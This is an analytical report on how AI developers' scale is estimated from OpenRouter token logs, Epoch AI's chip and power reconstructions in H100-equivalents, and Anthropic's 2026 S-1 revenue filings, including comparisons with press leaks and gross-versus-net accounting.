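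OpenRouter used to be a tiny part of the market. In the second week of November 2025 it handled about 4.7 trillion tokens, a rate of 20 trillion a month. Around that time, Google's and OpenAI's APIs together handled about 560 trillion a month. In the last full week of November 2026, OpenRouter handled 250 trillion, a rate of more than a quadrillion a month, which is well above what Google announced for its own API in April. OpenRouter's total for the whole year, 3.13 quadrillion tokens, was still slightly smaller than Google's total for May alone.

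OpenRouter says it "isn't the whole market", but a more serious problem is that its customers aren't typical. Fortune (2026) describes the rankings as showing use in "developer circles". A router is most useful to people who want to try new models or switch to whichever is cheapest that week. A bank that has settled on one model can buy it directly from the developer or through its usual cloud company. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, calls OpenRouter a wholesale marketplace for tokens and distinguishes it from the routers that large companies run inside their own networks. Those companies' traffic never reaches the public rankings.

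Such customers favour cheap models, as one would expect. Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money, so a token from a closed model costs, on average, about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model.

Anthropic is an extreme example of how token share and spending share can differ. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an analysis that gave it about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending. If that is right, customers were paying about seven times as much for an average Anthropic token as for an average token from anyone else. Ranking developers by tokens instead of spending would move Anthropic from a wide lead to a minor position.

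### The rise of Chinese models

The most widely quoted finding from these logs is that Chinese models' share of traffic rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. Other counts also show a rise, but their figures differ. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* described an earlier OpenRouter study of 100 trillion tokens, in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% during 2025. CodeSOTA reported that Chinese laboratories' share rose from 15% to 52% in the year to April 2026.

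The sources disagree partly because they calculate shares of different totals. CodeSOTA's shares are of the top nine developers' traffic, not of all traffic on the service. The weekly figures in the press seem to have a similar limit. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5 to 11 October, with 86.7 trillion for Chinese models and 19.0 trillion for American ones. The remaining 66 trillion tokens, well over a third of the total, are not assigned to either country, and models from other countries are very unlikely to account for all of them.

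The most likely explanation is that the national totals include only the models near the top of the ranking. In Chu's report, the five leading models, all Chinese, add up to 81.8 trillion tokens. That leaves less than 5 trillion for all other Chinese models on OpenRouter combined, which is hard to believe when Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba all have popular ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) also supports this explanation, since it gives its Chinese total alongside the number of Chinese models in the top nine.

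If so, the Chinese share in that October week was 82% among the top models and at least 50% of all traffic, and probably much more. The limit would also explain why Chu reports that Chinese use grew by 51% in a week when total traffic grew by less than 4%. Such a gap can easily arise if an already popular model moves up into the list and its tokens start to count.

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion tokens that week, nearly half of the Chinese total and almost a quarter of all OpenRouter traffic. With so much traffic going to one cheap model, a few big customers switching models could move the national shares by several points. In the week to 22 November, the Chinese total fell by 6.7% although total traffic rose by 8.2%. Yicai Global put the Chinese total at 111 trillion out of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%.

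Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, also runs a router for AI models and publishes an index of its traffic. According to MarketScale, Chinese open-weight models handled 29% of the router's tokens in June 2026, up from about 11% in April. OpenRouter's figure for June was much higher, at 48%, which shows that the level depends heavily on which service's customers are counted. But the share rose on both services, so the increase is probably not limited to OpenRouter's users.

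The two services' spending figures are close. MarketScale reports that Chinese models took less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway, at about a tenth of the price per token of the leading American models. This is consistent with their share of tokens, since if 29% of tokens cost a tenth as much as the other 71%, they should account for about 3.9% of spending. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries had reached 56% of Vercel's tokens by August. By then, the average price per token had fallen by 23%.

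The logs are therefore good evidence that Chinese models have become a normal choice for cost-conscious programmers, including many outside China, but they are a poor guide to the market as a whole. The six leading Chinese developers together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be surprising if Chinese models did half of the world's paid AI work and that work were similarly valuable.

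### Who serves the tokens

OpenRouter's rankings credit tokens to a model regardless of which company runs it. This usually makes little difference for closed models, but it can make the developer of an open-weight model look several times as active as it is.

Epoch AI's study of GLM 5.3 Flash, which 张 describes, shows how quickly a developer's share of its own model's usage can fall. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) launched the model on OpenRouter at half its normal price, but the first rival hosts appeared within hours, and Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days.

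Other figures from the same weeks are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) reported that outside services handled about 75% of GLM-5 token calls on OpenRouter in the 24 hours before 16 September.

In Chu's October ranking, GLM 5.3 Flash came second with 12.2 trillion tokens for the week. If Z.ai's share was still 22%, Z.ai served about 2.7 trillion of those itself, and other companies served the remaining 9.5 trillion. The 12.2 trillion total shows how much people rely on a model that Z.ai designed, but the 2.7 trillion is closer to the traffic that Z.ai can charge for, monitor or cut off.

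The gap may be wider for DeepSeek. Epoch estimates that about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek and the rest goes to other hosts. If DeepSeek charges less than those hosts, its share of tokens would be higher than 8%. Epoch also found that open-weight developers lose most of their share when they charge more than the cheapest host, so they have little room to raise prices.

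DeepSeek may not much mind that other companies serve most of the customers, because this lets it keep its own chips for building the next model. 张 reports that DeepSeek puts more than 70% of its compute into training rather than inference. A low share of tokens served is a sign of weakness if the developer wanted those customers, but it can also result from a sensible use of scarce compute.

Developers could get some control back through licences. Cloud platforms that host Chinese open-weight models usually pay the original laboratory nothing, according to a Rhodium Group finding relayed by 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Moonshot has tried to change this with the licence for Kimi K3, which requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft,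 Amazon and Google earn from K3 services. It isn't clear that a court would enforce such terms, because it's legally unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

Closed models can raise the same problem when a partner runs them. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count the chips Microsoft uses for this as OpenAI's compute. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from these services but has received none since the companies renegotiated in April 2026. OpenAI's announced token counts refer to its own API platform, so they appear to leave this traffic out. They are too low as a measure of how much work OpenAI's models do, but about right for the traffic that OpenAI manages and gets paid for.

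No log covers the open-weight models that companies download and run on their own machines, and the large cloud platforms publish little about the ones they host. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on the growth of three start-ups that specialise in running open-weight models (Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI), along with OpenRouter's figures. He expects Amazon and Microsoft also have a large share of this business, but hasn't seen either break down usage by type of model.

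## Reconstructions of computing capacity from chips, electricity and spending

Developers can keep their token counts private, but the chips they need to produce tokens are hard to hide. Chipmakers report their sales to investors, data centres draw enormous amounts of electricity, and the centres' cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Researchers use this evidence to estimate how much compute each developer has.

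The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI (2026), which measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and at its peak it performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Other chips count in proportion to their own peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. The TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them are equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s (2.3 million H100e).

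### Owning chips and using them

Most of the leading developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis that SpaceX owns and had been using for its own developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The deal moved about 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic without changing how many chips SpaceX owned.

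The largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, at about 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Roughly three-quarters of Google's compute was in TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

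To get such figures, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but not a full count of chips, so Epoch AI works out which types were shipping and what they cost, and converts the revenue into units. For example, if Nvidia earned $30 billion from a chip priced at $30,000, it sold a million of them. As a check, Epoch AI compares its totals with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation.

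Dividing the chips among owners takes more judgement. The evidence includes comments on earnings calls, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some of the chips in the ownership data were still in transit or waiting for installation. The data leave out chips smuggled into China and the small number of chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

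The computing capacity a developer uses is a better indicator of its power than the capacity it owns, because the company that rents the chips decides what they work on. The owner has a different kind of power, since it can rent the capacity to someone else when the lease ends.

### Who used how much in December 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five American developers. Two of them, Google DeepMind (which develops Gemini) and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are divisions of larger companies. The estimates include capacity used for research, training and inference. The table adds the median estimates for a year earlier, which come from Epoch AI's methodology.

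| Developer | Dec. 2024, million H100e | Dec. 2025, million H100e | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimated share of them |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimated share of them |
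| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | company statements and satellite images |

The methodology page now lists a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. This estimate assumes a one-in-three chance that part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site, was already running on 31 December.

These estimates support only a partial ranking. SpaceXAI almost certainly had less computing capacity than OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, because the top of its interval is below the bottom of each of theirs. It probably had less than Meta too. It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more, because OpenAI's whole interval lies inside DeepMind's.

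Suppose that the five estimates are independent and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the median and interval in the table. The probability is then roughly 62% that OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind, 79% that DeepMind was ahead of Anthropic, and 68% that Anthropic was ahead of Meta.

The same calculation gives a probability of about 92% that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, but Epoch AI considers OpenAI's lead almost certain. The weak assumption in the calculation is that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both power figures came from OpenAI, which probably defined power the same way in each case, so a mistake about the definition would move both estimates in the same direction without changing their order. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic and spent far more on compute.

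The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares the leading developers' capacity with the worldwide total, about 20 million H100e bought by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five developers had 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share would be 51%, although the longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, image and video models, open-weight models and the products of smaller developers.

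That leaves the leading developers some room to grow faster than the chip industry, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the supply of new chips.

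### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, which it reported in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That last amount of power would supply about 1.5 million average American homes. Converting power capacity into a number of chips takes several steps, which Epoch AI describes in its methodology.

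One has to decide what the gigawatts refer to. IT power is what the computing equipment draws at its peak, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. The ratio between them is called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

IT power = facility power ÷ PUE

If OpenAI meant facility power and its data centres had a PUE of 1.4, only 1.36 of the 1.9 GW would reach the computers. Epoch AI puts the chance that OpenAI meant facility power at 10%, because the industry more often quotes IT power and because 1.36 GW would run little more than a million H100e, which seems too low. Epoch AI's model also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts (MW) either way and for small errors in OpenAI's own count. Its median estimate of IT power is 1,950 MW.

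OpenAI hasn't said how many chips of each type it rents. But it relies mostly on Nvidia and tends to sign contracts lasting several years, so the chips it added in a given year should resemble what Nvidia sold around then. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, the model would assign 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, or 40,000 chips of each.

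The mix of chips depends on how long they take to go from the seller to a working data centre. Epoch AI assumes between half a quarter and two quarters. CoreWeave, one of the few companies to have published a figure, first reported about three months and later "within weeks". Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer delay would mean that fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells.

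An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt supports 688 H100e. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports 1,210. With the same power, a data centre full of GB200s therefore has 76% more compute than one full of H100s. OpenAI's estimated fleet comes to about 890 H100e per megawatt, between the two.

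Several of these inputs are uncertain, so the researchers run a Monte Carlo model. A computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input, with likelier values coming up more often, and calculates the total. The median total is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. The interval is only as reliable as the ranges the researchers chose for the inputs, and they had little evidence for some of those ranges.

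### Anthropic's capacity

Anthropic's power figure comes from OpenAI, its main rival. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* made public a memo that OpenAI sent its investors in April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". In it, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 GW, compared with its own 1.9 GW, and said that its lead was growing. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small. Epoch AI allows for a large error, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW and a median of about 1.38 GW.

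OpenAI's method needs a change here because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips. Many are Amazon's Trainium2. The largest group of them is at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 700,000 chips and more than 600 MW of IT power. The model's median assumption is that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of Anthropic's power. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e, while a megawatt of the Nvidia chips and TPUs that make up the rest provides about 977. The average is

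0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per MW

and the total is

1,380 MW × 861 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Most of the uncertainty about Anthropic's computing capacity comes from the power figure, which is taken from a competitor's memo. At the same average efficiency, 1.0 GW would mean 0.86 million H100e and 1.9 GW would mean 1.64 million. The chip mix matters less, because raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million.

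The known facts about Amazon's chips fit the estimate reasonably well. The Indiana campus alone had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi had about 200,000 more, and Anthropic was probably the main user there too. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. Amazon has disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, Anthropic was using about 58% of those chips, which is plausible because it is by far their largest outside customer.

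### Checking power against spending

Money offers a second route to the same quantity. If a developer rents its compute, then

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Spending reports usually cover a whole year, but a fast-growing company spends much more in December than in January, so the researchers first have to estimate its spending rate at the end of the year. For Anthropic in 2024, they can only estimate capacity from spending, because no power figure exists. Anthropic's reported spending was $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100e.

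The two methods can be compared for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. The spending model converts this to 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, very close to the 1.74 million estimated from electrical power. The estimates for the end of 2024 agree less closely, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Because spending and power are different kinds of evidence, the two estimates for 2025 would be unlikely to agree so closely if both were badly wrong.

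Anthropic is harder to reconcile. Its $6.8 billion was about 42% of what OpenAI spent in 2025, but the memo gave it 74% of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons:

- Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, so that it paid for only a few months of it in 2025.
- Its compute may be cheaper, because Trainium chips and TPUs cost less than Nvidia's.
- Its chips may do less computing per megawatt.
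- The power and spending figures may rest on different accounting methods.

Lower efficiency can't explain much, since Anthropic still has 68% of OpenAI's total when both are measured in H100e. Late growth and cheap chips seem to be more likely explanations. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $12 billion. For 1.19 million H100e, that works out to about $1.15 per H100e-hour. Epoch assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 for rented compute in late 2025, so $1.15 is quite plausible for a fleet with so many Amazon chips.

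A much lower power figure would also be hard to reconcile with the data centers. If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's power, or about 0.8 GW, the Indiana campus would have taken more than 0.6 GW of it, leaving less than 0.2 GW for Mississippi and all the Nvidia chips and TPUs. Any motive OpenAI had to make Anthropic look weak doesn't explain the mismatch either. It would have led OpenAI to understate Anthropic's power, but the spending figures suggest, if anything, that 1.4 GW is too high.

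### Compute inside Google and Meta

DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest intervals because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that 69% were installed and running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to Google Cloud. Part of that half also serves DeepMind's models, because Cloud sells Gemini to businesses. The model assumes that 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half are for DeepMind:

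0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Multiplying 3.42 million by 46% gives about 1.57 million, almost the same as the published median. The two DeepMind percentages involve much guesswork. With the same number of running chips, a total share of 32% would give 1.1 million and a share of 67% would give 2.3 million.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training. If half went to Cloud, only 10% would be left for Search, advertising, YouTube, maps and the consumer version of Gemini, which is implausible. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, or they must use different definitions.

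Alphabet's accounts also help in estimating how much compute Google DeepMind has for research. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in expenses for "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research. OpenAI's research and development cost $19 billion that year, of which about $8 billion was compute. Google gets more compute for its money because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so DeepMind may well have had around a million H100e for research alone.

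Meta uses many of its chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. It owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of these to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds about 90,000 rented ones. The split is based on scattered remarks, and Epoch AI calls the resulting range "vibe-sy" on its methodology page. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, and analysts on a podcast put the recommender systems' share of its chips at 50–60%. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute".

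Even if the shares were exact, each parent company could change them. Google could give DeepMind more chips by turning away cloud customers or scaling back its advertising models. This would be expensive, but OpenAI has no comparable reserve to draw on. The owners' totals therefore reflect some of the developers' power that the estimates of use leave out.

The estimates are also inconsistent about the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI counts the compute behind Claude on other companies' clouds because Anthropic pays for it, and this compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which might add as much as 25%. In the table, OpenAI has 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic. The ratio would be about 1.6 if both totals excluded these chips and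 up to 1.8 if both included them.

### From capacity to work

A developer's total compute doesn't show how much of it serves customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which would leave about 870,000 H100e for each. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, so it probably had less than 600,000 H100e for customers. Such figures may become easier to get, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers.

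H100e also measure chips' peak performance, which is higher than their actual output. Some chips sit idle for part of the day, and busy chips seldom reach the peak speed on the specification sheet. If two developers each have a million H100e, and one averages 20% of peak output while the other averages 40%, the second does twice as much computing, but the estimates don't measure this difference.

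Peak arithmetic speed is often a poor basis for comparing chips used for inference. To generate each token, a language model's chips have to read its parameters from memory, and their arithmetic units often sit idle until the data arrives. Large models are also spread over many chips that must exchange intermediate results. The speed of the memory and of the links between chips can therefore matter more than the number of operations per second. Epoch AI says that H100e conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit.

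*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li combined this index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do almost 80% more of this work than a year earlier. A developer with mostly new chips may be able to run many more agents than one with the same number of H100e in older chips.

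The number of tokens a chip can serve also depends on the requests. When Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could serve, it had to choose a particular model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and several types of request. An ordinary request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, while the longest agent request had 128,000 tokens of input and the same amount of output. H100e therefore can't be converted into tokens at a fixed rate, let alone into finished jobs.

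### Chinese developers

The estimates of use don't yet include any Chinese developer, which Epoch AI attributes to its greater familiarity with the American industry.

For now, the available figures cover China as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. If China's share was the same at the end of 2025, when the world had bought about 20 million H100e, the country had about 2 million. All Chinese companies together would then have had only slightly more than OpenAI used. They could have had more, because they can also rent compute abroad and smuggled chips are hard to count.

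Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site has an estimated 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. It provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, little more than half of Anthropic's average, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less computing for the electricity they use. Comparing Chinese and American developers by gigawatts alone would therefore make the Chinese ones appear to have almost twice as much computing capacity as they do.

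Huawei's ownership of the chips at Horinger doesn't show who uses them. Without that information, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba can't be placed in the table.

### Changes during 2026

The estimates stop at December 2025, and the totals have changed a lot since. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them to equal 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

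No complete update exists, but Epoch AI has traced some of the larger changes. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had gained about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and 200,000 at the Indiana campus. Adding these to the December estimate brings Anthropic's total to about 1.67 million H100e, excluding its part of Colossus 2 and anything else it rented. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e available after giving up Colossus 1, because Colossus 2 had grown quickly. SpaceX then agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e to Google from October.

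OpenAI hasn't published a newer power figure. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing by only 3x per year, so Anthropic has probably been catching up. If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending throughout 2026, OpenAI would end the year with about 5.2 million H100e and Anthropic with about 4.8 million. That gap is far too small for these methods to show which company is ahead.

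## Financial filings and press reports: revenue and contracted compute

Until October 2026, outsiders had to piece together the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic from leaks and executives' remarks. On 26 October, Anthropic publicly filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. It amended the filing on 2 and 10 November. The S-1 covers Anthropic's revenue since it began selling its models in 2023 and its contracts for future compute. Readers can also use it to check the earlier leaks.

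### Revenue and run rates

A company records revenue when it delivers a service. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company records $100 a month, and outside auditors check the accounts at the end of the year. Run-rate revenue takes the revenue from a recent month or so and scales it up to a full year. It shows how fast a company is earning now, but nobody has to audit it.

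A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end, according to You and Bye. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion. These figures are consistent, since revenue would have been $5 billion if the run rate had climbed in a straight line and about $3.6 billion if it had grown by the same percentage every month.

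Growth was even faster in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter and $11.555 billion in the second, for a half-year total of $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing added third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion. The 2026 figures are unaudited, but investors can sue a company that misstates them in a prospectus.

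Anthropic also gave a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that it adds two parts, the usage charges of the last 28 days and one month of subscriptions, each scaled up to a year. Suppose that customers ran up $5 billion of usage charges in 28 days and paid $1 billion in subscriptions that month. The usage part would come to

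$5 billion × 365 ÷ 28 ≈ $65 billion

and the subscriptions to $12 billion, for a run rate of $77 billion. A 28-day window always contains four weekends, which helps because businesses use AI less on days when their offices are closed. It can still catch an unusually busy or quiet month.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion. That is less than the $81 billion run rate mostly because the middle of the quarter was in August and sales kept growing afterward. The company warns, with good reason, that its run rate isn't a forecast. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

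### How accurate the leaks were

The leaks about Anthropic's revenue were very accurate. In August, Fortune (2026) reported figures for the first two quarters from company documents. In October, Bloomberg reported a third-quarter figure, which Mowshowitz (2026) used in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* to judge the company's growth. The largest error was in a second-quarter projection in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, published before the final figures existed.

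| Quarter of 2026 | Press figure | Where it appeared | Revenue in the S-1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | Fortune | $4.731 billion | about 0% |
| Second (projection) | $10.9 billion | The Next Web | $11.555 billion | −6% |
| Second | $11.5 billion | Fortune | $11.555 billion | −0.5% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | Bloomberg | $16.956 billion | −1% |

Readers could calculate Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 without a leak. The October filing described it only as 86 times the revenue of the fourth quarter of 2024. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) multiplied that earlier quarter's revenue, $197 million, by 86 to get about $16.9 billion.

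Leaked run rates are harder to check, but they seem to have been accurate too. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gave a run rate of $47 billion for late May, and four times the second quarter's revenue is $46 billion. The run rate was reportedly $65 billion by the end of July. If it then grew at a steady percentage rate to $81 billion at the end of October, it would have been about $67 billion in mid-August, the middle of the third quarter. Four times that quarter's revenue is $67.8 billion.

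A larger figure also circulated in September. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese report on a study by Rhodium Group, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $100 billion a year. This matches the $105 billion that You and Bye had calculated in August. It would be too high for Anthropic alone, which was still at $81 billion at the end of October.

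Journalists can also misread public filings. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. But the company's total compute and infrastructure expense for those months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn's figure may include other research costs, such as salaries.

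### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published nothing comparable to Anthropic's S-1. Its latest reported run rate, from August 2026, is just over $40 billion, three times what it was a year earlier. The accuracy of the Anthropic leaks is only weak evidence for this figure, because Anthropic was about to publish its accounts and anyone who passed on a false number would soon have been found out. Fortune also warns that the two companies may calculate their run rates differently.

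There aren't even rumoured figures for Google's AI revenue, because it has no clear boundary. If better Gemini answers in Search lead people to see more advertisements, the resulting money counts as advertising revenue. Google Cloud sells Gemini tokens, but it also sells storage and databases and rents out chips. Epoch AI concentrates its revenue data on "pure-play" AI companies, which have little other business.

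Adding Google Cloud to the other two would also count some money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Google $40 for the chips, the two companies record $140 of revenue between them although the bank spent only $100. The research firm Exponential View tries to remove such overlaps. You and Bye cite its estimate that the generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for more than half of that, but nobody can say how much of the rest is Google's.

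### The same sale in two sets of accounts

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company where they already have an account. Anthropic records the full price of such a sale (gross booking), while OpenAI records only its own share (net booking). Futurum Group argues that gross booking inflates Anthropic's headline figures relative to companies that report net.

The size of the effect depends on two numbers:

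net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − *s* × (1 − *k*))

Here *s* is the share of sales made through cloud companies, and *k* is the fraction of the customer's payment that the developer keeps. Until April 2026, Microsoft kept about 80% of what it earned from OpenAI's models, so *k* was about 0.2. A cloud company that only handles the sale would keep much less. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, with *k* = 0.8 as an example of a more ordinary arrangement.

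| Share sold through clouds | Developer keeps 80% | Developer keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $15.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
| 50% | $14.7 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 75% | $13.8 billion | $6.5 billion |

If half of Anthropic's sales went through clouds, OpenAI's old convention would cut Anthropic's revenue by 40%, to a little under $10 billion. This could change the ranking of the two companies. Under that convention, Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion would fall to OpenAI's $40 billion if clouds handled about 48% of its sales.

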